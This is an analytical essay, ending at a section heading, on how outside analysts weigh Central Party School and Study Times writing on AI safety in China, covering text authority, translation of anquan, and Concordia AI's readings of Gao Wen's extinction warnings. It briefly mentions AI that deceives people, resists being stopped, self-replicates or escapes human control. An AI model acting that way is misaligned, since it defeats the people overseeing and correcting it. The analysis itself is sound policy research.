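# How outside analysts read Central Party School writing on AI governance

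## What the Central Party School is and what it publishes

The Central Party School in Beijing is the Chinese Communist Party's highest school for training its officials. It publishes a newspaper, Study Times (学习时报), in which officials and scholars explain policy to other officials, and some of the articles are about artificial intelligence. Analysts abroad read these articles for clues to what the party thinks about AI safety, as does Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that writes for foreign readers. The clues are hard to weigh because an article needs approval from the editors of a party institution but not from any leader, which places it somewhere between private opinion and policy. Its exact standing depends on what the school is, who writes for the newspaper, and where a signed article ranks among the party's other texts.

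### The school and the leadership

The school trains senior and middle-ranking cadres, meaning party and state officials. They include ministers, provincial leaders, county party secretaries, the heads of the largest state-owned companies, and younger officials in line for promotion. About 2,700 local party schools rank below it. According to gov.cn, the Central Committee, the body of a few hundred senior members that formally runs the party between congresses, issued regulations for all these schools in 2019 and later revised them. Article 5, printed in China Youth Daily (2025), requires the schools to teach, do research, and advise party committees and governments. Article 8, printed in Zhaotong Daily (2025), requires leading officials to teach at least 20% of the hours in the main classes each term.

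In March 2018 the party merged the National Academy of Governance into the school. The academy had trained civil servants since 1994 under the State Council, China's cabinet. The merged institution kept both names, so the long form "Central Party School (National Academy of Governance)" appears in bylines.

The school's presidents are senior party leaders. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping's 'chief of staff' Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*, reported that Cai Qi became president in June. Cai ranks fifth in the party and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, its top leadership body. Mai (2026), in *Why the new party academy role*, notes that Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping both ran the school while each was heir apparent, Hu from 1993 to 2002 and Xi from 2007 to 2012. However, Chen Xi, who was president from 2017 until Cai took over, never sat on the Standing Committee. An executive vice-president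 runs the school from day to day, and the president's rank does not show that he has seen a particular article.

Xi has said bluntly that the school serves the party. In *习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*, a speech to a national conference on party schools in December 2015, he said that party schools must "bear the party's surname". At the school's ninetieth anniversary in 2023, he described its mission as training talent and offering advice for the party, according to 12371.cn's *习近平在中央党校建校90周年庆祝大会暨2023年春季学期开学典礼上发表重要讲话* (2023). Cai Qi repeated the formula to the heads of party schools in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official urges Party schools to break new ground* (2026). Still, scholars at the school have sometimes gone further than the leadership. In 2008 a group of them published a blueprint for political reform that included freedom of the press, which the leaders never adopted. No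 one there is likely to publish such a proposal today.

Most of the school's advice to party leaders never appears in public. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, explains that scholars from the school and a few other institutions prepare research reports for Central Committee decisions and lectures for the Politburo, the party's top two dozen leaders. Wang cites He Yiting, then a vice-president of the school, who wrote in 2018 that internal publication was the most important way for its experts to give advice. A professor's advice to the leaders on AI therefore probably goes into a report that outsiders do not see. Articles in Study Times have a different and much larger readership.

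### Study Times and the people who write in it

The school launched *Study Times* in September 1999 and publishes it on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays through its own press. According to its masthead, the paper is for intellectuals and for party and government cadres at every level, and it is the party's only newspaper devoted to study, on open distribution in China and abroad. It also published Hsiung (2016), *传统文化是独特战略资源*, an admiring excerpt from a book about Xi that an American scholar edited, so its range of authors is wider than one might expect.

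Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, can reach readers through study packs put together by other institutions. In May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology's propaganda department sent party committees a reading pack on official conduct, *深入贯彻中央八项规定精神学习教育专题学习材料* (2025), for staff and students to study in groups. After a text by Xi and a set of party regulations, the pack includes an article by the Study Times editorial department. The article has no individual byline and represents the position of the newspaper as a whole. The Central Party School can also publish as an institution in other outlets. Its executive committee signed *Contributing the Party School's Strength to Building China's Autonomous Knowledge System* (2026) in People's Daily.

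How much a signed article reveals about government plans depends partly on who wrote it. Some authors are the school's own teachers, who explain the leadership's line to officials and may know a lot about party theory but little about machine learning. Others are serving officials. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translates Chinese policy texts, and its *Original Source* page for Study Times includes an article by the head of the commission that oversees state-owned enterprises, on how to carry out a Central Committee decision about reforming them. Because that work is part of the official's job, the article is better evidence of what the government will do than a teacher's article would be.

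University party secretaries are also officials. A secretary heads the university's party committee and usually outranks its president, but has no authority over national AI policy. Outside scientists and think-tank scholars do not write as party officeholders. CSIS lists a think-tank fellow, Xiang Haoyu, who writes on China's diplomatic partnerships. The computer scientist Gao Wen, for example, writes about AI for party readers. Such a scientist may understand the technology far better than the other authors but have the weakest claim to express the party's position. The groups overlap because a professor can also hold a party post, and a byline does not always list both roles.

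The school's journals reach narrower audiences. *Chinese Cadres Tribune* (中国党政干部论坛) is a magazine for officials, and the school's academic journal (中共中央党校（国家行政学院）学报) carries longer papers, mostly written by and for scholars. *Theory Trends* (理论动态), a bulletin for officials, is best known for running the essay "Practice is the sole criterion for testing truth" in May 1978. Deng Xiaoping's allies used the essay against those who wanted to keep to everything Mao had said. Outsiders pay attention to the school partly because of episodes like that one.

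### Why outsiders read such texts

The main reason is that party leaders argue in private. Wang distinguishes a classified channel, an internal one (neibu, 内部) and an open one (gongkai, 公开). Officials dispute policy in the internal channel, and the open publications carry what the leaders have settled on. The leaders' positions appear in set phrases called tifa (提法), which lower officials repeat word for word to show loyalty. One is "integrated approach to development and security". When an article on AI repeats this phrase, readers learn very little about AI, so the informative parts are those where the author could choose the words.

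Outside analysts have fewer other sources than they once did. Wang writes that foreigners have less access to Chinese archives and policymaking institutions than they had before Xi. A 2021 data law also sharply restricts what people in China may send abroad. Texts written for cadres may also be better evidence than those written for foreigners. In *Strengthening the CCP's "Ideological Work"*, Blanchette found that the party's internal discourse presents a much darker view of the outside world than Beijing's external messaging, which emphasizes peace and cooperation. That finding was about ideology, so it doesn't show that officials also speak differently to foreigners and to each other about AI safety.

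The leaders' public statements on AI are few and general. Some of the most important come from Politburo study sessions, meetings of about two hours at which an expert lectures the leaders on one subject and Xi then speaks. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, Party staff choose the lecturer and shape the lecture to fit the leader's priorities. One professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be three dress rehearsals. A session therefore tends to confirm and publicize a view the leader already holds, and seldom develops a new one. CSIS's *Translation Tag* page makes the more modest claim that sessions can signal which issues the leaders think important.

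The Politburo held sessions on AI in October 2018, with Gao Wen as lecturer, and in April 2025, with Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. The public gets no lecture or transcript from these sessions, only a readout, which is an official published summary, mostly of Xi's closing remarks. ChinaTalk called the second readout one of "precious few" direct statements by Xi on AI, and its passage on risk is only a few phrases about monitoring, early warning and emergency response. To learn how officials understand those phrases, analysts have to read longer, less authoritative texts, such as those in Study Times.

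Alice Miller, who practised the technique at the CIA and later as an academic, recalls in China Heritage's *Analysing the Chinese Leadership in an Era of Sex, Money and Power* that analysts first developed it to study Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Miller grants that it had shortcomings when they applied it to China, but it also had real successes at a time when there was little else to go on. Wang objects to how people use it now, because they overstate the authority of a fragment or draw political conclusions from how often a word occurs in a single speech.

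### Which texts count for more

Specialists rank a text chiefly by the standing of whoever issued it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes a scheme by Miller and Michael Swaine, then at the Carnegie Endowment, that sorts Chinese commentary into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. An editorial in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, is authoritative because the paper represents the Central Committee. A piece signed by an individual scholar or party member carries less weight than one written or approved by a committee. Wang uses a similar scale, from editorials through "commentator" articles to general articles, and calls signed pieces by influential people in the party "semi-authoritative". CSIS's *Original Source* page on Qiushi, the party's leading theoretical journal, ranks it high because ministers, provincial leaders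 and the top leaders themselves write there.

Put together, and extended downwards to academic work, this gives roughly the following order.

| Text | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| A speech by Xi Jinping | The party checks its other documents against his speeches. |
| A Politburo readout or plenum resolution | An official account of what the leaders said or agreed; a plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee. |
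| A ministry document | It directs officials in one field and puts the leaders' decisions into practice. |
| An essay in Qiushi or People's Daily | The weight depends on the byline, from an unsigned editorial down to an individual contributor. |
| A signed Study Times article | One author's view, which the school's editors thought fit for officials to read. |
| A scholar's paper | One author's view, for other scholars. |

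Party offices themselves use a similar order. In the May 2025 study guide from Beijing Institute of Technology (2025), the required reading begins with eleven speeches, articles and meeting reports under Xi's name, including the Politburo session on AI, and ends with a document on digital education from nine ministries and agencies. The eleven run from newest to oldest, but the ministries' document, from 11 April, comes after an item from mid-March, so whoever compiled the list seems to have sorted it by rank first and then by date. Essays on AI by Gao Wen and two other scholars are optional. The guide comes from one university and covers one month, but it was written for use inside the party, not for foreign analysts.

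The ranking is less settled than a table suggests, and Wang calls such rules general principles, not laws. Wang gives the most policymaking authority to documents that the leaders approve collectively, such as the report to a party congress, which goes through several thousand proposed revisions in a year. Holly Snape, in ChinaTalk's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, also ranks that report above everything else, as does CSIS's *Original Author* page, though it adds "arguably". On that view, a resolution should outrank a speech. The difference matters less under Xi than it would under a weaker leader, because he delivers the congress report and presides over the meetings that produce the rest.

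A ministry document and a People's Daily editorial both fall in the middle and are hard to rank against each other. By Miller's test, the editorial should carry more weight, because the People's Daily is the Central Committee's newspaper and the Committee stands above any ministry. But officials have to carry out the ministry's document, so it is usually better evidence of what will happen to AI companies.

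Articles published under pen names are harder to classify by authority. People's Daily runs comments on foreign affairs under the name "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China". Swaine first classed them as quasi-authoritative and later as "at best" a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source. Wang, writing in 2025, still calls their messages authoritative. Experts disagree even about this well-known column in the party's main newspaper, so any judgment of how authoritative an occasional contributor to Study Times is will likely be imprecise.

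Descriptions of Study Times differ. CSIS describes it as a journal of "authoritative analysis of Party directives", which a reader could easily take to mean that its articles are authoritative. By the Miller and Swaine standard, signed articles are not. That standard is the better guide here because the newspaper publishes both the head of a state commission and a think-tank fellow. Headlines tend to obscure this distinction. *Beijing must harness AI to boost China's image on the 'global stage'*, Jane Cai's report for the South China Morning Post, covers a Study Times article about ChatGPT and propaganda. The report names the article's sole author, Li Chunyan, but the headline attributes the advice to a "party newspaper".

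Political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that non-authoritative media give outsiders a sense of "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". A signed Study Times article on the dangers of AI is good evidence of those bounds because it shows that, the week it came out, the editors of a party newspaper considered its argument fit for officials to read.

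## How articles are selected and translated

People who read Study Times in English see only the articles that someone has chosen to translate or summarise, and very few of those are about AI. Three are easy to find. SCMP reported on Li Chunyan's article about ChatGPT and propaganda. *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), a front-page article by the party secretary of Renmin University, is available in English on Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. Concordia AI summarised an article by Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo in 2018. Of the three, only Gao's was presented to English readers as a warning about safety. The organisations that foreign analysts rely on for Chinese AI texts mostly translate material other than Study Times articles.

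### Who translates what

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has its own translation team, and its work is easy to check. Its translation of the April 2025 Politburo readout on AI, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), gives the Chinese source and an archived copy, and names the translator, Ben Murphy, who finished two days after Xinhua published the original. Translator's notes explain terms and background. Murphy also publishes English equivalents for Chinese technical terms, with comments on many of them, in the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*.

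CSET's recent translations include guidelines on how China should write AI standards (*Translation Snapshot*) and a government plan for AI in education (*“AI + Education” Action Plan*, 2026). A search found no translation by CSET or DigiChina of a Study Times article on AI.

DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translates texts and asks specialists to comment on them. In *Translation* (2018), their version of the first Politburo readout on AI, its editors pointed out that China's official media had given considerably less detail in English than in Chinese. For the 2025 session, DigiChina used CSET's translation and published comments in *Forum* by eight specialists, including one from CSET and two from Concordia. The field is small, and analysts read the same translations and each other's work. Helen Toner of CSET, for instance, credited Concordia with observing that the session's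 lecturer worked on computer vision and not on the currently booming parts of AI. Analysts who agree about a text may therefore not have reached their views independently.

CSIS set up its translation project, Interpret: China, in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It lists four translations from Study Times, on finance, diplomatic partnerships, state-owned enterprises and law, but none of the ten translations under its AI tag are from Study Times. (One comes from Study Press, but that is a publishing house under the party's Propaganda Department.) Scholars and research institutes wrote six of the ten, and the other four come from party or government bodies or report on what officials said. Leadership texts are more prominent in the technology category, where the three newest entries are all Politburo readouts, including the April 2025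 readout that CSET also translated.

The evidence on the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, is thinner. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University commented on four texts that CSIS had translated: an academic article, a research institute's white paper, a report of a vice-minister's speech and a report of a cabinet meeting. None came from the Party School. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Creemers wrote that together they sketched the parameters of China's approach to advanced technology, which is a broad claim to base on four texts.

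A translator interviewed in City Journal's *Parsing China* said that the party translates its highest documents into English, but that much of the material a level or two down, including what party schools teach from, has no English version. A signed Study Times article is also not binding, so a translator with limited time has good reason to translate a regulation first.

### Concordia AI's position in Beijing

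Of these organisations, only Concordia has looked in party publications specifically for signs of concern about AI safety. It publishes a newsletter, occasional long reports on the state of AI safety in China, and a website of translated expert views. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it describes itself as an independent social enterprise with no government funding or affiliation. It also discloses that it advises on AI safety policy in China and has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, though it says that work was unrelated to the report. One of its listed roles is deputy chief expert on a safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee.

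This position gives Concordia knowledge that an office in Washington lacks. Its staff run forums with Chinese scientists and follow what those scientists say from year to year, so they can tell when someone is repeating an old view to a new audience or when a choice of speaker is odd.

The drawback is a possible bias, which is harder to see. Concordia needs to keep working in Beijing, and promoting international cooperation on AI safety is one of its three main lines of work. Evidence that Chinese officials share foreign worries helps that work, and harsh criticism of officials or client companies would make it harder. Still, Concordia publishes unwelcome findings. In its 2024 report, it wrote that China's top leaders were promoting both AI development and safety "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and in the newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* it criticised a long safety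 report by Alibaba for not discussing catastrophic risks. Any bias probably affects which experts Concordia covers and how generously it reads an ambiguous phrase much more than it affects the facts it reports.

### What the selection leaves out

Concordia says in its review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), that its section on expert views focuses on people who had expressed concern about frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI systems, and that other Chinese experts hold different views. This focus is sensible for a newsletter about AI safety, but it means that readers can't use the newsletter to judge how common the concern is.

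Suppose a reader has seen translations of five Study Times articles that warn about AI escaping human control. Those warnings were a major theme if the newspaper ran ten articles on AI that year, but marginal if it ran two hundred. The reader can't tell which from the translations alone. To find out, someone would have to collect every article the newspaper ran on AI over a fixed period, including the routine ones about factories and government services, and count how many mention such risks.

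Concordia has counted conference forums this way. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 15 of 107 forums in 2024 were about safety or governance, up from 10 of 133 the year before. At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, none of the seven AI forums was about either. These figures are informative because they include the forums on other topics. None of the organisations above appears to have published an equivalent count for Study Times.

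Other translators select articles differently, but their methods don't fix the problem. CSIS considers who wrote and published a document and how widely others cite it. It also considers whether the document shows the range of debate, gives the official line, makes a new argument that might affect policy, or sends a signal. A routine article on AI by a party-school teacher would do poorly on most of these criteria. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, has let its readers vote on what to translate.

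*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a study in the translation journal Babel, compared 335 of CSIS's translations with their Chinese originals. It traced the archive's ideological slant more to the choice and framing of texts, which repeatedly presented China in terms of security competition and economic development, than to systematic differences between originals and translations. The study covers all subjects in a single archive, so it doesn't specifically measure bias in translations of writing about AI. But it suggests that checking a translation against the Chinese, as careful readers usually do, would miss most of the slant.

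### One word for safety and security

Translations can also mislead analysts. CSIS's *Translation Matters* examines a 2020 State Department study that based key inferences about China's long-term intentions partly on a problematic translation. In texts about AI, the most troublesome word is anquan (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security".

The difference between safety and security matters to engineers. In *Not All anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University, borrows a simple distinction in which safety is about whether a system harms its surroundings, and security is about whether threats in the surroundings harm the system. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a stronger focus on national security and crime, but standard Chinese uses anquan in both names. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to keep anquan for safety and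 use another word, anbao (安保), for security. The proposal doesn't change laws or official titles, so it will not help much with party texts.

A translator therefore has to work out the meaning of anquan from context, starting with the word next to it. In guojia anquan (国家安全) it has to be "national security", and in wangluo anquan (网络安全) it is "cybersecurity". But rengong zhineng anquan (人工智能安全), literally "AI anquan", could mean "AI security" or "AI safety", so the translator has to find out what danger the author has in mind. The subject is security if thieves might steal a model's data, and safety if the model might cause an accident with no attacker involved. Some dangers involve both, such as a terrorist using a model to develop a biological weapon.

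Often the author names no danger. In those cases Concordia's 2024 report uses "AI safety/security", and so does *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. The double term is ugly but accurate, and it shows readers that the translator could not decide.

The party's own translators do choose between "safety" and "security" when they translate anquan. They used "safety" for AI in the official English text of the July 2024 Third Plenum resolution, which set out the leadership's economic and social plans. Concordia noticed that official translations of some earlier documents had used "security" instead. The new wording may reflect a change of policy, but it is mainly evidence of how the party wanted foreigners to understand the clause, because officials in China read the resolution in Chinese, where the word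 was still anquan. Sheehan's approach is better because it relies on the clause's place in the resolution. He found it listed after food, drug and biological safety, and concluded that it concerned large-scale threats to the public.

Even when "safety" is the correct translation, it may not mean what a foreign reader expects. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) describes Chinese AI safety standards that require developers to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions and guard against 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Colville argues that foreigners who see China converging on their idea of AI safety have overlooked this political meaning. His warning is fair for the regulation of public chatbots, but it applies less clearly to essays and resolutions, which may concern quite different dangers. Sheehan points out that the plenum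 resolution dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section.

### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Chinese leaders have said since at least 2018 that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Two words in this slogan are ambiguous. The first, anquan (安全), can also be translated as "secure", as DigiChina did in 2018. The last, kekong (可控), could mean that people must be able to control AI systems, or that China must control its own AI technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

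A similar phrase, zizhu kekong (自主可控), has only the second meaning. CSET translates it as "autonomously controllable", which a reader who knows AI but no Chinese could easily mistake for a reference to autonomous machines. DigiChina explains that the phrase means free of problematic foreign dependencies or interference.

In April 2025 Chen Yixin, who heads China's civilian intelligence service as minister of state security, used the slogan in a long essay on national security in the party journal Qiushi. Concordia summarised the essay's paragraph on technology, which names only AI. Chen writes that AI is developing explosively, that advanced countries are maliciously trying to stop others from catching up, and that new technologies could reshape civilisation, global power and the way societies are governed. He concludes that China needs better risk assessment and prevention to keep technology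 "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia took the slogan to suggest that Chen was concerned about loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

Sheehan had read the same slogan very differently. He wrote that when leaders used it in earlier years, the context suggested they cared about national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems. He published this almost eight months before Chen's essay, so he was not judging Chen, and the slogan's meaning could have changed in between. Readers have to judge what it means in Chen's essay from the surrounding text, which contains several details that may help.

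| What to look for | Suggests loss of control | Suggests national security and sovereign control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the controlling | People, over machines | China, over its own technology |
| The danger | AI that deceives people or resists being stopped | Foreign blockades, espionage, hostile propaganda |
| The remedy | Testing models, alignment research (making AI pursue what people intend) | Domestic chips and software |

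The April 2025 Politburo readout, for example, contains both phrases. In CSET's translation, "autonomously controllable" appears in the paragraph on advanced chips and basic software. The slogan appears three paragraphs later, at the end of the passage on risk, after the call for monitoring and early warning. There, at least, "controllable" probably doesn't refer to foreign suppliers. But the readout names no specific risk, and two Concordia analysts writing in DigiChina's forum called it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered frontier risks.

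Chen's paragraph is more mixed. The call for risk assessment fits Concordia's reading. The timing does too, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that a Politburo session in February 2025 had put AI risks under public security, beside disasters and production accidents. But the complaint about advanced countries fits Sheehan's reading. The harms Chen lists are changes to civilisation, power and government, which AI could cause even with people fully in control of it. Concordia's 2024 report also found that the minister and the ministry had written mostly about AI security, and that in September 2023 the minister had described generative AI as a tool of public opinion warfare.

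Concordia's inference is too strong. A minister reveals little by repeating a slogan that leaders have used for seven years, and the rest of the paragraph shows only that Chen thinks AI is risky in some broad sense. He may have had loss of control partly in mind. Better evidence would be the ordinary Chinese word for loss of control, shikong (失控), or the phrase "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but Concordia's summary of the paragraph includes neither. Xi endorsed the phrase in October 2023, and Sheehan treats it as a much clearer sign of concern about safety.

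## Whose view a Study Times article expresses

A foreign reader who finds a warning about AI in Study Times could draw four conclusions from it. The safest is that people are allowed to raise the idea in front of officials. It is riskier to conclude that officials have read the warning, and riskier still to conclude that the Central Party School agrees with it, or that China's leaders do. Outside readers have drawn different conclusions from different articles. Concordia AI took two articles by a scientist as a sign that warnings about extreme risks were reaching party elites. A South China Morning Post headline presented one author's ideas about propaganda as advice from a party newspaper. Massimo Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religion, took an essay by a university's party secretary as the party's ideological line.

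### A scientist's warning about extinction

Gao Wen is a scientist who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. According to Concordia AI's Spring 2024 report, he wrote two articles in November and December 2023 for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's Publicity Department. He noted the risk that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything people can) would lead to the "extinction of humanity", and he called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned. The report doesn't name the school's newspaper, but it is presumably Study Times.

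Concordia concluded that Chinese experts had mostly discussed extreme risks at AI conferences, but that some were now doing so in venues "directed more towards party elites than scientific audiences". The article supports that much. Editors at a party institution accepted a text that mentioned human extinction, so in late 2023 a prominent scientist could raise the subject in front of officials.

The claim that such warnings had only "begun" to appear there is harder to support, because it implies a comparison with earlier years of the same newspapers. The section on party venues gives just two examples, Gao and another scientist, Zhu Songchun. Arguably, a third appears elsewhere in the report. An engineer at a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, warned that humanity might not survive losing control of AI, though most of the engineer's article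 was about how generative AI threatens political, military and economic security.

Gao already held this view two years earlier, when he was the last of seven authors on a paper about the dangers of AGI, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*. In it, Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues (2021) traced the danger to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people could not control. They proposed assessing an AGI's capabilities, motives and behaviour, and strictly limiting its basic values during development. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), cites the paper as a notable early example of concern among China's elite scientists. Since Gao was repeating an earlier opinion, the new thing in 2023 was the readership. This supports Concordia's reading and makes it less likely that the party had recruited a scientist to float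 a new line.

It also matters how much of an article is about risk, and the summary in the Spring 2024 report leaves that out. Another text by Gao from around the same time gives some idea. It is a long article on AI and economic development, *人工智能前沿技术和高质量发展解析*, which a bulletin for schoolteachers in Chengdu reprinted in December 2023. The bulletin doesn't name the original publication, and Gao writes of risks to human survival, not of extinction, so this may well not be either of the articles Concordia described.

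The Chengdu reprint is about 17 pages long, and roughly a tenth of it is about risk. Much of that is routine calls for laws, standards and ethical rules. Gao discusses the danger to human survival in one sentence, writing that it may come with AGI and needs strict prevention. He is franker than one might expect in the surrounding sentences, where he writes that progress on large models has come mostly from trial and error, that the mechanism behind their new abilities is unclear, and that the world still knows very little about how to build a safe AI system. He later recommends that China study the dangers of AGI and adjust its development strategy accordingly. In principle that could include slowing down, though he doesn't suggest it.

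Most of the article is about catching up with the United States. Gao complains that China lacks computing power and good Chinese-language data, and that the United States has almost five times as many of the world's most influential AI scholars. He warns that whoever first achieves "strong" AI will control what comes next, and that China will be at a disadvantage if it falls behind. Gao directs Pengcheng Laboratory, and he praises its computing system at some length. An official who read the whole article would probably remember the case for more chips and money.

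If Gao's Study Times article had similar proportions, the summary "a leading scientist warned officials about extinction" would be true but would give a poor idea of the article as a whole. Gao and whoever published him evidently saw no contradiction in asking for faster development and warning about where it might lead.

### Whether officials read it

Study Times is written for officials, but that doesn't show that they read a particular article. It would be better evidence if an official cited the article or a party committee assigned it for study.

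Gao's writing has left a few traces of this kind. The Chengdu bulletin came from a workshop for teachers of morality and law, whose mentor recommended his article alongside a speech by Xi Jinping and a piece on protecting farmland. The Beijing university study guide of May 2025 listed an essay on AI by Gao as optional reading. The people who compiled these materials therefore thought his work was worth passing on. But schoolteachers in Chengdu are not party elites, and a reading list doesn't show whether anyone noticed one sentence about human survival.

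A speech can be better evidence than an article because there may be a record of who attended. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, spoke about AGI at an event of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a body that advises the government but has no direct power to make policy. His topics included whether people might lose control of AI and how China could gain an advantage in developing it. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #9* reports that the audience included several of the conference's vice-chairs and Wang Zhigang, who by then was no longer minister of science and technology. Senior political figures therefore heard a scientist discuss loss of control, but what they thought of it is unknown.

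In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #9*, Concordia described the speech as part of "a trend of increasing discussion" of AGI and its risks in government venues. That wording is careful, because discussion can increase without persuading anyone. But Concordia goes further by predicting that more such talks will help the scientific consensus on AI risks grow into an international political one. This is a hope, and it is natural for an organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety.

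Gao's lecture to the Politburo, which Concordia mentions right after describing his articles, makes officials more likely to take him seriously, but it doesn't show that the leaders share the views in those articles. He gave the lecture five years before the articles and four years before ChatGPT. ChinaTalk suggests that the session served to clarify how officials should carry out the 2017 national AI plan. Nothing in the public record shows that he spoke to the leaders about extinction, let alone that they agreed with him.

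### The claim that long essays are always signals

On 25 May 2026 Study Times published an essay by Zhang Donggang, the party secretary of Renmin University, on AI and China's "autonomous knowledge system". The phrase is the party's slogan for scholarship, especially in the social sciences, that relies on Chinese experience and Marxist theory instead of Western concepts. Introvigne, writing in Bitter Winter, a magazine about religious liberty and human rights, compared the essay with an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV. He wrote that a long theoretical essay in Study Times "is always a signal" and means the party is setting out an ideological line to guide cadres, academics and policymakers.

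Introvigne's claim has some merit. Zhang is a party official and was writing about party theory on the front page, where he would hardly have contradicted the leadership. But "always" is much too strong, since Study Times comes out about 150 times a year and has a wide range of authors. Introvigne limits his claim to long theoretical essays, which excludes much of what the paper publishes. Still, he gives no example of an earlier essay that announced a new line. Without comparing essays that were followed by a new line with essays that weren't, a reader can't tell whether an essay signals a change or is just an official writing about his job.

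Introvigne is right that Zhang's essay expresses party ideology, but Zhang was following an existing line. Xi called for an autonomous knowledge system when he visited Renmin University in April 2022, four years before Zhang, the university's party secretary, explained how AI fits in. Zhang may have added the connection with AI. According to Introvigne, he calls AI a new form of "general intellect", Marx's term for the knowledge that a society builds into its machines. In this account, AI helps to construct the knowledge system, and Marxism keeps AI to the "correct value orientation".

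The school certainly agrees with Zhang on the slogan, but the evidence for that is the article by its own executive committee in People's Daily, not Zhang's essay. Zhang works at a different institution and signed the essay in his own name. The editors' decision to print it shows that they found his view of AI acceptable and probably useful, not that they adopted it.

The essay is weak evidence about AI safety. Introvigne credits Zhang with acknowledging extraordinary dangers, but he describes none that resembles Gao's. The essay's language could easily mislead someone searching translations for signs of concern about alignment. Liu and colleagues wanted to restrict an AGI's values because it might otherwise endanger people. Zhu, according to *AI Safety in China #9*, wants AGI to have values from traditional Chinese philosophy, while Zhang wants the values to come from Marxism. All three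 want AI to have the right values, but an AI system could satisfy Zhang by giving orthodox answers and still be dangerous in the way that worries Gao.

Introvigne also notes that Zhang did not mention surveillance, which the Pope warned about. He argues that this silence "is not accidental", because raising the subject would call into question practices that the party considers indispensable. He may be right about the party, but an essay about the theory of knowledge could have left out surveillance simply because it was off topic. The omission would be stronger evidence in an article about AI and policing.

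### Whether the leaders agree

Li Chunyan, whose article was the subject of the South China Morning Post's headline, wrote about AI as a tool for China's messaging abroad and as a content-control problem. The headline begins "Beijing must harness AI", which is odd evidence of the leadership's views because it is advice. Someone who writes that Beijing must do something probably thinks it isn't yet doing enough of it.

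Officials shared Li's general concern. The minister of state security called generative AI a tool of public opinion warfare in 2023. Concordia's Spring 2024 report describes a national standard on generative AI security that a government standards body completed in February 2024. The standard is mostly about content. It calls for developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, of which 96% must be acceptable. It lists deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks but includes no concrete measures against them.

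At the time, the government's actions on AI fitted Li's idea of the danger far better than Gao's. Readers could not have learned this by comparing the two articles, since both had passed the same kind of editorial check and Gao was much more eminent. They needed a minister's words and a technical standard to see which view was closer to government policy.

Analysts can read a single article more carefully by separating the points the author takes from the leaders from those he adds. In the Chengdu reprint, Gao cites a Politburo meeting of April 2023 that called for attention to developing AGI, for a good environment for innovation, and for guarding against risks. The leaders had thus endorsed concern about risk, but only briefly and without naming any particular danger. Gao added the threat to human survival, so that part of the article is the best evidence of his own views, though it is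 also where he has the least authority from the leaders.

A reader who counts Gao's articles as evidence of the leaders' views should also count essays by people with more power over policy. Yin Hejun, then the minister of science and technology, published one in a magazine overseen by China's internet regulator, and Concordia summarised it in the same report. Yin called AI the "largest variable" in national competitiveness and wrote that "development is the greatest security", though he also supported AI ethics and international cooperation. Because Yin ran a ministry that makes AI policy, his essay should count for more than Gao's articles, and it supports the opposite conclusion about the leaders' views.

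Concordia AI makes a much stronger claim for Politburo study sessions than for Zhu's speech, calling them "important signals of top political priorities" in its newsletter. Such sessions can also show up in later policy documents. ChinaTalk gives the example of a 2021 document on blockchain in which the industry ministry quoted a 2019 study session. If a ministry quoted Gao on extinction, that would be comparable evidence that his warning had reached higher levels of government.

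Official concern later became more explicit, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. Gao's articles may have been an early sign of this, but one success picked out afterwards is weak support for the method, because the failures are easy to forget. In 2008, scholars at the Central Party School published a plan for press freedom, and a reader who took it as a sign of the leaders' intentions would have been badly wrong.

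## Checking an article against what the leadership says and does

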